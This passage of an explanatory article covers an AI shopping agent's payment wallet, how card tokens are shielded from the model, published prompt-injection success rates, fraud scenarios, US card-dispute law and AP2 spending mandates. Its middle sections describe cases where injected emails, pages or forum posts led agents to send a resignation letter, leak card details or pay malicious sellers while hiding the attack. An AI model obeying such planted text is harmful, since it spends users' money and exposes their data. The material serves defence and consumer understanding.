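The difference matters because a model can't reliably mark part of the text it works from as secret, as Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* explains. If that text includes the token, a malicious page may be able to get the model to repeat it. Pasting a card number into the chat is unwise for the same reason. Auth0 sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its explanation is standard.

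DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* describes the alternative, in which a separate program called a broker holds the secret. The broker doesn't read web pages for instructions, so a page can't talk it into anything. Applied to the Wallet, the method could work like this:

1. The model reaches the payment form and asks the broker to fill it in.
2. The broker checks that the shop and the total match the user's approval.
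3. It enters the token into the form.
4. It covers the digits before the model receives the next picture of the page.
5. The model places the order and reads the result.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. Most checkout forms display the card number as it is entered, so the model could read the token from the screen even if it never typed a digit. Step 2 is difficult because the card form on a shop's page often comes from a processor's web address instead of the shop's own, so the broker would have to check both addresses.

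Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model isn't shown the password when a dot signs in with 1Password. It would be odd to hide a shop password from the model but show it a payment token, so separate software probably fills in the token too. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

Asking the dot won't settle the question, since a model can give a confident and wrong account of how it works.

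If the model reads the digits, a short-lived security code would make a token in an old chat log nearly useless. It would help less against a page that misleads the agent during checkout.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists sensible safeguards, including a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. The list doesn't show how often these safeguards fail, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published attack success rates for dots.

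OpenAI tested Operator, its 2025 browser agent, on 31 prompt injection scenarios and reported the results in the Operator system card, a safety report published at launch. The attacks worked 62 percent of the time without safeguards and 23 percent of the time with the final model. OpenAI also added a monitor, a second model that checked for suspicious content and could pause the agent. In a separate test, the monitor caught 99 percent of 77 attacks.

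By December 2025, OpenAI was training an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent in Atlas, its web browser. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI updated the agent to resist the attack, but wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

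The most recent figures are for GPT-6 Sol, a relative of the GPT-6 Astra model that runs dots. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from October. The model scored 99.99 percent against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones, which place instructions in outside content such as a web page and are the main threat to a shopping agent.

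A score of 97.13 percent means that about 1 attack in 35 succeeds. If each attack had the same independent chance, an agent that met 24 of them would be about as likely as not to fall for at least one:

1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50

Real attacks aren't independent, and most shops contain none. An attacker can also keep rewriting a page until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for many of the defenses were near zero. A test with a fixed set of attacks may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

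Anthropic has reported similar progress. In August 2025 it tested its browser agent for Chrome on 123 cases, and its safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. That November it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model against an attacker that could adapt, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. Such hidden attacks are especially worrying for Wallet users, who may know only what the dot tells them.

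#### Tests with shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on a shopping agent that the researchers had built with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and Agent Payments Protocol. Simple prompts were enough to push a chosen product up the agent's ranking, using text in the product information, and to get the agent to disclose private user data.

The researchers built this agent themselves, with a model that was already small by 2026 standards, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for dots. It does show that signing the order doesn't protect the steps before it. If an attacker changes the ranking, the user can receive an accurate request to approve the attacker's product.

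In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with AI agents as both customers and businesses. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. The customer agents paid without asking anyone, which a dot can't do through the Wallet.

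The strongest evidence for hiding the card number comes from *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025). Li and colleagues gave a commercial browser agent a user's card details and asked it to shop. A post on a popular forum led the agent to a site the researchers controlled, and it gave the site the card details in all ten trials. A current model would probably do better, but an agent that has never had the real number can't reveal it, even when fooled.

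### Five failures and what should stop them

#### A web page misleads the dot

The first defense is the model's resistance to the attack. OpenAI then runs a separate check before the dot acts. If both fail and the attacker wants a purchase, the user still has to approve it on a review screen, which may show an unfamiliar shop, an extra item or someone else's address.

A rough calculation shows how much protection the approval might add. If 1,000 pages attack the dot and 2.87 percent succeed, the rate for GPT-6 Sol, users would see about 29 misleading approval requests. If they missed changes as often as people did in the online banking experiment, they would approve about 6 of the 29 if the changes were obvious and about 18 if they were subtle.

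Attacks that don't involve a payment never reach the review screen. A misled dot could give a stranger the user's address or details from a connected email account. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. This kind of failure may leave no charge, receipt or other sign for the user to notice.

The best protection is to limit what the dot can reach. Xcelcor notes that the dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, so one approved login can last well beyond the task. A user shopping for a lamp, for example, doesn't need to leave the dot signed in to their email. The Cloud browser settings control which sites the dot may open.

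#### The shop is fraudulent

A convincing fake shop can mislead an agent without prompt injection. In August 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart store and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet treated the site as suspicious or left the checkout to the user. In others it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

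With the Wallet, the user in those runs would have seen the order before payment, and the shop would have received a token instead of the card number. But the review screen helps only if the shop's name looks wrong to the user, and a name like "Harbor Lamp Outlet" could belong to a small business or a week-old scam.

Before the launch, Visa planned a stricter safeguard that would let agents use cards only at merchants approved by OpenAI, according to Global News. It isn't clear whether the Wallet has this restriction. OpenAI says businesses can accept Wallet payments with their existing systems, which suggests they don't have to apply for approval, though OpenAI could still block known scams.

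If the user approves an $80 lamp from a fake shop, the immediate loss is $80. The shop may also try to charge the token again, and it keeps the user's name, address, phone number and email, which are useful for later scams. The first sign of fraud may come weeks after the purchase, when the tracking number still hasn't updated. Searching for an unfamiliar shop's name with "scam" before approving a purchase takes less time than disputing the charge.

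#### The item is wrong

Agent error is probably the most common of the five, since it needs no attacker. In early tests of Operator, before OpenAI added safeguards, the agent made harmful mistakes, such as ordering the wrong food, on 13 of 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation reduced this risk by about 90 percent. Models have improved greatly since then, but the test is still a good reason to have the review screen.

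The screen works best for catching mistakes that appear in the order, such as three lamps instead of one. It is much less useful when the item's name is right but the item is unsuitable, such as a lamp that has a European plug or needs a bulb the user can't buy locally.

The dot may also choose poorly without making an error. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had AI agents choose products from simulated shopping pages while varying prices, ratings, labels and positions. The agents favored certain positions on the page, and those positions differed between models. Small changes to a product description could also greatly increase a seller's share of purchases. A user who sees only the chosen lamp can't tell whether the dot would have picked another if the page had listed them in a different order.

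The user may lose only the return postage, or the whole price if the item is nonrefundable. They will usually notice the problem when the parcel arrives. If an item has a size, a plug or a compatible model number, it is worth asking the dot to state those details in the chat and checking them on the product page.

#### The price or terms change after approval

The safeguards here are the new approval that the Wallet's terms require and any limit on how much the merchant can charge to the token.

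Price changes are easier to catch. If the user approved $66.30 and the bank's alert shows $76.30, the user can see the $10 loss within seconds, but only if the alert is on and they remember the approved total.

Other terms can change without affecting the amount. Suppose the dot prepares a $240 hotel booking with free cancellation, but by the time the user approves it, only the nonrefundable rate is left at the same price. The charge still matches the approved amount. Park doesn't list cancellation terms among the details on the review screen, so the software may not ask for approval again. The user would then find out from the confirmation email or when trying to cancel.

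Approving promptly reduces this risk, because prices and stock have less time to change. For travel and event tickets, the user should read the confirmation the same day, when the merchant may still be willing to correct a mistake.

#### Someone copies the token

A thief could use malicious software on the shop's checkout page to steal the token. A fake shop receives the token directly. If the model reads the digits, a misled agent might also reveal them.

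The network's restrictions on the token should then prevent further use. How well they do so depends on details that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. For a token from the $66.30 order, the possibilities include:

| Limits on the token | The most a thief could charge |
|---|---|
| One charge only, already made | Nothing |
| Reusable, but only at the same shop and for up to $66.30 each time | $66.30 per charge at that shop |
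| Any online shop, with a security code that expires in minutes | Up to the available credit, but only for those minutes |
| Any online shop, with a fixed security code | Up to the available credit until someone notices |

The last case is unlikely because card industry rules require some protection on tokens. Visa also promised continuous fraud monitoring for payments under its agreement with OpenAI, which could catch a thief who has a working token. Even in the worst case, cancelling the token leaves the user's other subscriptions and saved payments working.

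The user would see a charge that matches no approval, but it may not look strange, because the thief could use a shop the user knows. A user who buys a lot through a dot may assume they approved an unfamiliar $45 charge and forgot about it. Comparing the statement with the approvals once a month would catch the charge.

### Was the card number ever the main risk?

When a card number is stolen, the issuer cancels the card and sends a new one, and US customers rarely end up paying for the thief's purchases. A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI has solved the part of agent payments that banks already handled fairly well, and left users with the harder part of making sure the agent buys the right thing.

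*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) comes closest to this view. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorized, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," she writes. A payment token would not prevent any of these mistakes.

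The agent in her example books without asking, while a Wallet user would approve each booking. The user should notice the wrong weekend if the dates are on the screen, but might not notice the distance to the beach or the missing bags. Wagman also points out that a signed record of an approval doesn't show whether the agent acted in the user's interest. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but if it later earned money from merchants, a dot might have a reason the user couldn't see for preferring one lamp over another.

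Hiding the number still limits how far a failure can spread. Suppose a dot shops at 50 different sites in a year. If it used the real card number, a breach at any one of them could lead to purchases anywhere, and the user would have to replace the card. With properly restricted tokens, the same breach exposes at most a number of little use outside one shop. A dot may also try shops that its user would never have visited, so this protection matters more to an agent's user than to someone who buys everything from the same three stores.

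Both arguments are sound because they concern different things. Hiding the card number limits the damage from some failures, but it doesn't make the dot any less likely to be fooled or to choose badly. The critics are right that most of the remaining risk lies in the purchase itself, but the token still matters, given how readily the agent in Li and colleagues' experiment handed over a real card number.

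Neither the token nor the Face ID check protects a card saved at a shop where the dot can sign in. Users can remove this risk by deleting their saved cards from those shops, though checkout will take a few seconds longer the next time they shop there themselves.

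## Refunds, disputes and charges the user did not approve

Park reports that users have to take cancellations, returns and refunds to the merchant, because it is the seller, and card disputes to the bank that issued the card.

Under the Wallet's terms, an approval covers only the order on the review screen. OpenAI accepts little responsibility itself, and its *Service terms*, updated on the day the Wallet launched, put most of the duties on the user. People who use dots are responsible for "transactions made on your behalf" and must give the dot suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the financial institution or payment provider.

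These two sets of terms may conflict. If a user approves one lamp and the dot orders three, then under the Wallet's terms the user seems to have agreed to only one. The service terms could still make the user responsible for all three, depending on whether the dot bought the extra lamps "on your behalf". Both are agreements with OpenAI, and they don't take away the user's legal rights against the card issuer.

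### Finding the charge and getting a refund

In the example of the $66.30 herb gift set, the receipt shows a card ending in 7306, but the user's card ends in 4821. The charge still appears on the statement for the card the user selected.

The amount is the easiest thing to search for on the statement, because the shop may appear under a parent company's name and the date may be a few days late. If $66.30 doesn't appear, the shop may have split the order into two charges.

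The different digits can also cause confusion when the user contacts the shop. If customer service asks for the card's last four digits, the user should give the ones on the receipt or, better, the order number. Returning an item in a physical store may be harder because the store's system may expect the card number used for the purchase, which differs from the one on the plastic card. The user can bring the order confirmation and ask for a refund to the original payment method, since the store might otherwise offer store credit.

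A refund follows the payment's route in reverse. The merchant sends a $66.30 credit to the token ending in 7306, Visa finds the real card in its vault, and the bank credits the account. This can work even if the token is no longer valid for purchases, as long as Visa keeps the record. It should also work after the user removes the card from the Wallet, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed that, so it is safer to wait for the refund before removing the card.

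Under US rules, the merchant has seven business days after accepting a return to send the credit, and the issuer has three more to post it, so a refund can take two weeks even when both meet their deadlines.

OpenAI says Wallet purchases still earn the card's rewards. The merchant is still the seller, so a card that gives extra points at garden shops should also give them for Wallet purchases from those shops. Issuers normally take the points back after a refund.

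### What US law gives credit card users

The main rule is Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, maintains the regulation and its official commentary. The regulation protects credit card users in several ways, each with its own conditions.

#### Unauthorized use

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 or the value of what the thief obtained before the cardholder notified the issuer, whichever is less. Use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

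The limit is usually $0 for online fraud. An issuer can charge the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the person using the card. According to the commentary, a card number, expiration date and security code don't identify that person, so the cardholder owes nothing when a thief orders online with only those details. A stolen Wallet token consists of the same details, so the same reasoning should apply.

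Visa and Mastercard also have zero-liability policies, and American Express makes a similar promise. These policies matter most when a thief uses the physical card, because the law could then leave the cardholder owing $50. They have conditions. For example, Mastercard expects reasonable care and prompt reporting, and Visa excludes some commercial cards. The policies also cover only unauthorized charges, so they don't help a user whose bank decides that the agent had permission.

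#### Billing errors

A billing error can be an unauthorized charge, a wrong amount, a missing refund, or a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, including deliveries that were late or contained the wrong item or quantity. Complaints about the quality of something the user has accepted don't count as billing errors.

The procedure has strict deadlines:

1. The user sends the issuer a written notice with their name, account number, the amount and the reason they think the charge is wrong. It must arrive within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the error.
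2. The issuer acknowledges the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the problem.
3. It investigates and resolves the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days after it received the notice.
4. Until then, the user doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue to credit bureaus.

Calling the bank is a good first step, but a call alone doesn't satisfy the requirement for written notice. Some issuers accept notices online, and the user can check for this option and find the correct address in the billing-rights section of the statement. If the user pays the card automatically through the issuer, a notice that arrives at least three business days before the payment date stops the issuer from collecting the disputed amount.

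#### Claims about the goods

When a merchant won't fix a problem with a purchase, the cardholder can raise the same claim against the issuer and withhold payment. This covers defective goods, but it has conditions:

- The user must first make a good-faith attempt to resolve the problem with the merchant.
- The purchase must cost more than $50.
- It must have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address.
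- The user can withhold only what they still owe for the item, so paying off the card ends this right.

The $66.30 order is large enough to qualify, but a $45 one wouldn't be. Whether the order meets the distance requirement is harder to judge because Regulation Z leaves state law to decide where an online purchase takes place. Suppose the buyer is in Ohio, the shop is in Oregon and the dot's computer is in Virginia. The order would meet the requirement if the purchase took place in Ohio, but not if it took place in Oregon. A lawyer might also bring up Virginia, though it has little to do with the sale.

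These limits matter less in practice because the card networks have their own chargeback rules. Visa and Mastercard generally let issuers dispute charges for defective or misdescribed goods without a $50 minimum or a distance test, often for up to 120 days. Because these rules are agreements among companies, a cardholder can ask the bank to use them but usually can't enforce them in court.

Small-business cards have less legal protection than consumer cards. The law limits their users' liability for unauthorized use, but the billing-error procedure and the right to withhold payment apply only to consumer credit. This affects some Wallet users because American Express small-business cards are eligible.

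#### Why the exclusion of debit cards matters

A different rule, Regulation E, covers debit cards, which the Wallet doesn't accept. If a thief uses a lost or stolen debit card, the customer's liability is limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, but it can reach $500 if they wait longer. Someone who doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days of the statement can be liable for all later ones that prompt reporting would have prevented. The card networks' zero-liability policies often cover these losses, even though the law allows banks to hold the customer responsible for them.

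Regulation E also gives debit card users no equivalent right to bring a claim about defective goods against the bank. They have already paid, so they have no payment to withhold. Because Wallet excludes debit cards, its users stay under the more generous rule.

### Four things that could go wrong with the $66.30 order

Suppose the user buys the herb set with a consumer Visa card on December 7, 2026. The shop promises delivery by December 14, and the bank sends the statement on December 20. A billing-error notice must then reach the bank by February 18, 2027. Visa's 120-day window for disputing a delivery or quality problem would end around April 13.

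| What happened | Route | Deadline | Useful evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set arrives broken | Merchant, then issuer | The shop's return deadline; about April 13 for a Visa dispute | Photos, the product page, messages to the shop | Refund or replacement |
| The set never arrives | Merchant, then issuer | February 18 for the written notice | The promised date, tracking, the address on the order | Refund, unless records show correct delivery |
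| The user approved the wrong item | Merchant | The shop's return deadline | The product page, the order confirmation | Refund only if the shop's policy allows it |
| The user never approved the charge | Issuer, immediately | February 18 for the written notice | No matching approval, an unfamiliar delivery address | The issuer removes the charge |

#### The set arrives broken

Newsroom America's account of OpenAI's announcement gives a defective item as its example of an eligible dispute. The user should contact the shop before the bank, because the right to withhold payment requires it and the shop can often send a replacement faster. Keeping the defective item also helps, since the shop may want it back before giving a refund.

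It shouldn't matter here that a dot placed the order. The shop sold a gift set with intact pots but delivered broken ones, and it would owe a human shopper the same remedy.

#### The set never arrives

Missing goods count as a billing error, so this case has a clearer legal procedure than the broken set. The issuer can't reject the claim without reasonably investigating whether the seller sent the goods as agreed. A Federal Trade Commission rule also requires online sellers to ship by the promised date, or within 30 days if they gave none. A seller that can't must let the buyer choose between waiting and cancelling for a refund.

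The outcome could change if the dot entered the wrong address. If the user approved an order addressed to their old apartment and the shop delivered it there, the shop would have done what the order required. The user would need help from the shop, the carrier or the new tenant.

#### The user approved the wrong item

Suppose the user wanted live plants but approved a review screen that showed a set of seeds, and the merchant delivered the seeds. Federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase just because it was a mistake, so the result depends mostly on the merchant's policy. The user may have to pay return postage, and some merchants don't take back seeds at all.

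The user would have a better case if the product page was misleading, for example by showing a pot of full-grown basil and mentioning the seeds only in small print. The dispute would then be about how the merchant described the goods. The user should save the page quickly, because the merchant may change it.

Reporting this purchase to the bank as fraud would be a mistake, because the bank would probably cancel the card and the approval record would contradict the claim.

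#### The user never approved the charge

Suppose a second charge of $66.30 appears, from a shop the user has never visited, and ChatGPT shows no approval for it. The user should call the card issuer right away, even while the charge is pending. The issuer can block the token or replace the card, though it may not open a formal dispute until the charge posts.

The legal limit on liability for unauthorized use doesn't depend on the 60-day notice, but sending the notice on time preserves the user's billing-error rights. The issuer must investigate before holding the user liable. The commentary suggests checking whether the purchase fits the user's usual pattern and where the merchant delivered the goods.

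A missing approval is strong evidence, but it may not settle the case if the parcel went to the user's home. A partner may have bought the item with the physical card. If a relative passed the security check on the user's phone, there would be an approval, but from the wrong person. If the user had registered that relative's fingerprint, the bank might argue that this gave the relative permission to buy things.

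A small overcharge is easier to resolve. If the user approved $66.30 and the merchant charged $76.30, the user can dispute the extra $10 as a wrong amount without denying that they bought the set.

### Is an agent's mistake an unauthorized charge?

The hardest case is when the merchant did nothing wrong but the purchase differs from what the user approved. Suppose the review screen shows the herb set, but the dot misreads the page and orders a candle set for the same $66.30. The shop then ships the candles, as ordered.

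Visa executive Jack Forestell discussed unwanted purchases by AI agents in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026). Visa plans to apply the same essential rules to agents' purchases as to others, which depend on whether the customer intended to buy and whether the merchant handled the sale properly. Forestell said the outcome might change if both did their part and something else went wrong, but he didn't say who would then pay.

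#### The argument that the charge was authorized

A person can have actual, implied or apparent authority to use someone else's card. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gives directly. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes along with that permission, such as paying for shipping. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's words or conduct lead others to reasonably believe that the person has permission, even if the cardholder has privately set limits.

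Apparent authority is the bank's best argument. Under the commentary to Regulation Z, a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker is liable for charges that exceed the permission given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

A federal appeals court applied the idea in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, but the pilot also charged about $89,000 in fuel for flights the company hadn't agreed to cover. The court held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no reason to know about the limit.

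By analogy, the Wallet user chose to use a dot, gave it a shopping task and connected a card. The merchant received a valid token and a normal order. It couldn't see the review screen and had no reason to suspect that the user wanted herbs.

#### The argument that it was unauthorized

The user can reply that a dot has much less authority than the pilot did. The pilot's card worked whenever the pilot chose to use it, while the Wallet is supposed to release a token only after the user approves a particular order. If the token identifies the buyer as an agent and the network knows that every purchase requires approval, the network or issuer will have a harder time claiming it reasonably believed the dot could buy anything. This argument is weaker against the merchant, which may see only an ordinary card number.

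The user also gets no benefit from unwanted candles if they offer to send them back. Keeping and burning them would weaken the claim.

An attack on the dot could strengthen the user's case. The commentary counts a transaction as unauthorized if someone initiates it through fraud. If a malicious page made the dot spend money without an approval, the user could argue that the attacker initiated the purchase. If the page also fooled the user into approving the order with Face ID, the bank would probably reply that the cardholder made the purchase. The user might still get the money back through a non-delivery claim if the fake shop sent nothing.

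#### Can software have authority at all?

Both arguments treat the dot like an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US agency law, says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

This may be bad for the user, because Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by a person other than the cardholder. If the dot is only a tool, a bank could argue that the cardholder used the card and made an error, like someone who types a quantity of 3 instead of 1. The user could answer that OpenAI runs the tool and is a legal person that exceeded its permission. The Restatement predates software that can shop for hours on its own, and a court might not find the Restatement's answer convincing today.

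#### What banks, consumer advocates and regulators say

Banks have reason to worry about fraud claims. A customer who regrets buying a $900 phone could blame the agent, and the bank would struggle to tell whether the agent had really made a mistake.

The closest public debate is over who should cover losses from scams on payment apps. Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center, have backed a bill that would protect people who are tricked into sending money themselves. Bank groups have opposed making banks cover these payments, arguing that it would be costly and could encourage fraud. The same disagreement would probably arise over payments made by AI agents. Advocates can point out that ordinary users can't inspect an AI model or fix its errors, and banks can argue that they can't either.

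ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, says that responsibility for unwanted purchases is not clearly divided among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer. It was assessing agents that buy without approval for each purchase, so the problem should be smaller with the Wallet. But responsibility for the candle order would still be unclear.

The CFPB doesn't appear to have said whether a purchase is unauthorized under Regulation E when an AI agent makes it without the user's approval. In 2021 it did say that a bank transfer is unauthorized under that rule if a thief tricks a customer into revealing account details and then uses them to make the transfer. That helps with fraud, but it offers little guidance on unapproved agent purchases that involve no fraud.

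For now, a bank would probably treat a purchase as authorized if it matches the review screen. If it doesn't match, the user has a good argument but could still lose the dispute. A bank may refund $66.30 as a courtesy to avoid a long investigation, but it would have more reason to contest a claim over a $3,000 laptop.

If the bank reverses the charge, the merchant can lose the payment, the candles and a dispute fee because of an error in OpenAI's product. A merchant that loses several sales this way has a good reason to block dots. If OpenAI had to cover these losses, it would have a direct reason to fix its software, but its published terms don't promise that it will cover them.

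### What the approval record can prove

The record of what the user approved could decide a dispute for either side. It supports the user if it lists one herb set but the shop's records list a candle set, and it supports the merchant if it lists the seeds the user now denies ordering.

The user should give the bank an exact description of the problem that it can check, such as "I approved one herb gift set for $66.30, but the order was for candles." The user should also include the date, the order number and any screenshot of the review screen.

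OpenAI holds the record, and there doesn't appear to be a public procedure for a merchant to request it during a dispute. Unless OpenAI or the card network passes it on, the merchant has only its own order data, which can't show whether anyone looked at a review screen.

Visa's existing rules for answering fraud claims may not help merchants much either. Since 2023, a merchant has been able to contest a claim by showing two earlier purchases with the same card that the customer didn't dispute. Those purchases must be at least 120 days old and share certain details with the disputed order, including an internet address or device. The first Wallet purchases won't be that old until March 13, 2027. Even then, a dot's cloud computer may have a different internet address each time, or share one with other users' dots.

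Merchants normally bear much of the cost of online card fraud, but card networks often shift it to the card issuer when the buyer has passed a recognized identity check. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the Wallet's security check qualifies. If it doesn't, a merchant could lose a dispute over an order that someone approved with Face ID.

### Have the card networks changed their rules?

Wallet purchases don't appear to have their own public dispute rules. Visa promised continuity in its June statement, and Mastercard's signed records of the user's intent could provide better evidence, but neither the statement nor the records require anyone to pay for an agent's mistake.

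American Express has the most freedom to offer new protection because it is both network and issuer, but its December expansion appears to add none. Apetrei reports that Wallet purchases keep the card's benefits and protections, subject to its terms, but mentions no extra cover for an agent's errors. The card's existing purchase protection may not help, since such benefits typically cover theft or accidental damage. An Amex cardholder planning an expensive purchase could ask the company in writing whether it would refund an item that the dot ordered by mistake.

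## Letting an agent buy within limits set in advance

Users must approve every purchase for now, but OpenAI expects them eventually to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, though it has given no date. Users would approve these purchases in advance, within bounds such as "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", as Steele quotes the company. The "enhanced safeguards" would include biometric checks and clear records of what users authorized.

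Visa described similar controls in June 2026, when it announced its agreement with OpenAI. At the event, Quartz reports, Visa executive Jack Forestell gave the example of someone asking ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and the AI picking a pair and buying it on its own.

| | OpenAI's plan, November 2026 | Visa's description, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Spending limit | Spending cap |
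| What the agent may buy | Purchase categories | Types of merchant |
| When | A set period | Not mentioned |
| When the agent must ask | Not mentioned | For purchases the user chooses |

None of these controls appears to have launched in the Wallet. The difference between the two lists matters because a card network can check the type of merchant but can't check a product category without information about the items. Payment messages contain a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business.

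### Four orders and one permission

When the user isn't there to approve each order, the software has to make the hard decisions it could otherwise leave to them.

Suppose a user gives a dot this permission: "household goods, up to $150 this month, no subscriptions". The dot then prepares four orders.

| Order | Total | Difficulty | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent and paper towels | $40 | The shop has preselected monthly delivery | Switch to a one-time purchase, then buy |
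| Lamp | $70 | The dot orders it at the same moment as the bath towels | Buy, which brings spending to $110 |
| Bath towels | $60 | Only $40 remains after the lamp | Refuse, or ask the user |
| Dog bed | $35 | It may not count as a household good | Ask the user |

The detergent order is within the budget, but it starts a subscription that isn't shown in today's total, so the software has to find the delivery terms on the page. A merchant can mark a charge as the start of a recurring payment, but that label is reliable for the network only if the merchant applies it correctly.

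The lamp and the bath towels cause what programmers call a race condition. The dot has spent $40 when it starts both orders. One process calculates $40 + $70 = $110, and the other calculates $40 + $60 = $100. Both results are below the $150 limit, so both orders go through and the user has spent $170.

To prevent this, the software has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step that no other order can interrupt. It then reserves $70 for the lamp before it checks the towel order. If the lamp payment fails, the software releases the $70. If the bank's response gets lost, the software should keep the money reserved until it confirms whether the payment went through.

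There is no right answer to whether a dog bed is a household essential. A rule based on the merchant's category code would probably refuse it at a pet shop and allow it at a supermarket, where the rule would also allow wine and gift cards. A list of permitted products is more precise, but the user has to anticipate everything they might need. A language model could make a sensible guess, but it would rely on the seller's description, and the seller could call a gift card a "household essential".

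Even a spending limit for "this month" needs a definition. The user may mean December or the next 30 days, and may or may not expect a refund to free up money for another order.

### How AP2 handles the absent user

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the best-documented design for this kind of permission. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. No source found so far says that the Wallet uses AP2, but OpenAI would have to build some version of this design.

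AP2 records permission in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network (if one is involved) and the company that supplies the payment token. Either mandate can be open, which means it contains the user's limits, or closed, which means it authorizes a specific order.

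When the user is present, AP2 works much like the Wallet. The merchant signs the final cart, a trusted screen displays the order, and the user approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This produces two closed mandates, each containing a hash computed from the signed cart, which ties them to that exact order.

When the user is absent, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the process in two:

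1. The agent turns the user's request into a set of limits.
2. The trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows the limits. The user's approval produces signed open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart with its own private key.
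5. The token supplier checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the cart against the open Checkout Mandate. Its processor then makes sure that the token belongs to this cart before taking the payment.

Ordinary program code must check purchases against the limit, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. That way, the text of a malicious product page can't get the limit raised.

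#### Applying AP2 to the household budget

The $150 limit is easy to express. For each order, the checker has to confirm that

amount already spent + amount requested ≤ 150

and then add the new amount to the total. With the lamp already paid for, the towels fail because 110 + 60 = 170. A date range can limit the permission to December.

A category limit such as "household goods" is harder to set. The limits in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* include named merchants and listed products, but not product categories. An earlier version allowed for categories through what PayPal describes as an "Intent Mandate", in which the user approved a budget, product categories or timing in advance. That is very close to OpenAI's plan. Developers can add a category limit to version 0.2, but they have to specify exactly how a computer should evaluate it. A product list isn't a full substitute,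 because AP2 doesn't support spreading one list over several orders.

There is no standard limit that rules out subscriptions either. AP2 has a recurrence limit, but it controls how often the agent can use the permission. It doesn't stop the agent from signing up for a monthly delivery.

When a merchant or token supplier can't tell whether an order like the dog bed fits the permission, AP2 sensibly lets it return an error and bring the user back to approve the order.

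AP2's protection against simultaneous orders is weaker. It forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it can't rely only on the agent following this rule. Whoever keeps the running total must also reserve the money. If the user has a Visa card and an American Express card in the Wallet, neither network sees the other's charges, so OpenAI would probably have to keep the total for both.

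At an ordinary checkout, which has no field for a mandate, OpenAI would also have to check the items itself.

### What security studies have found

#### Valid steps that add up to a wrong result

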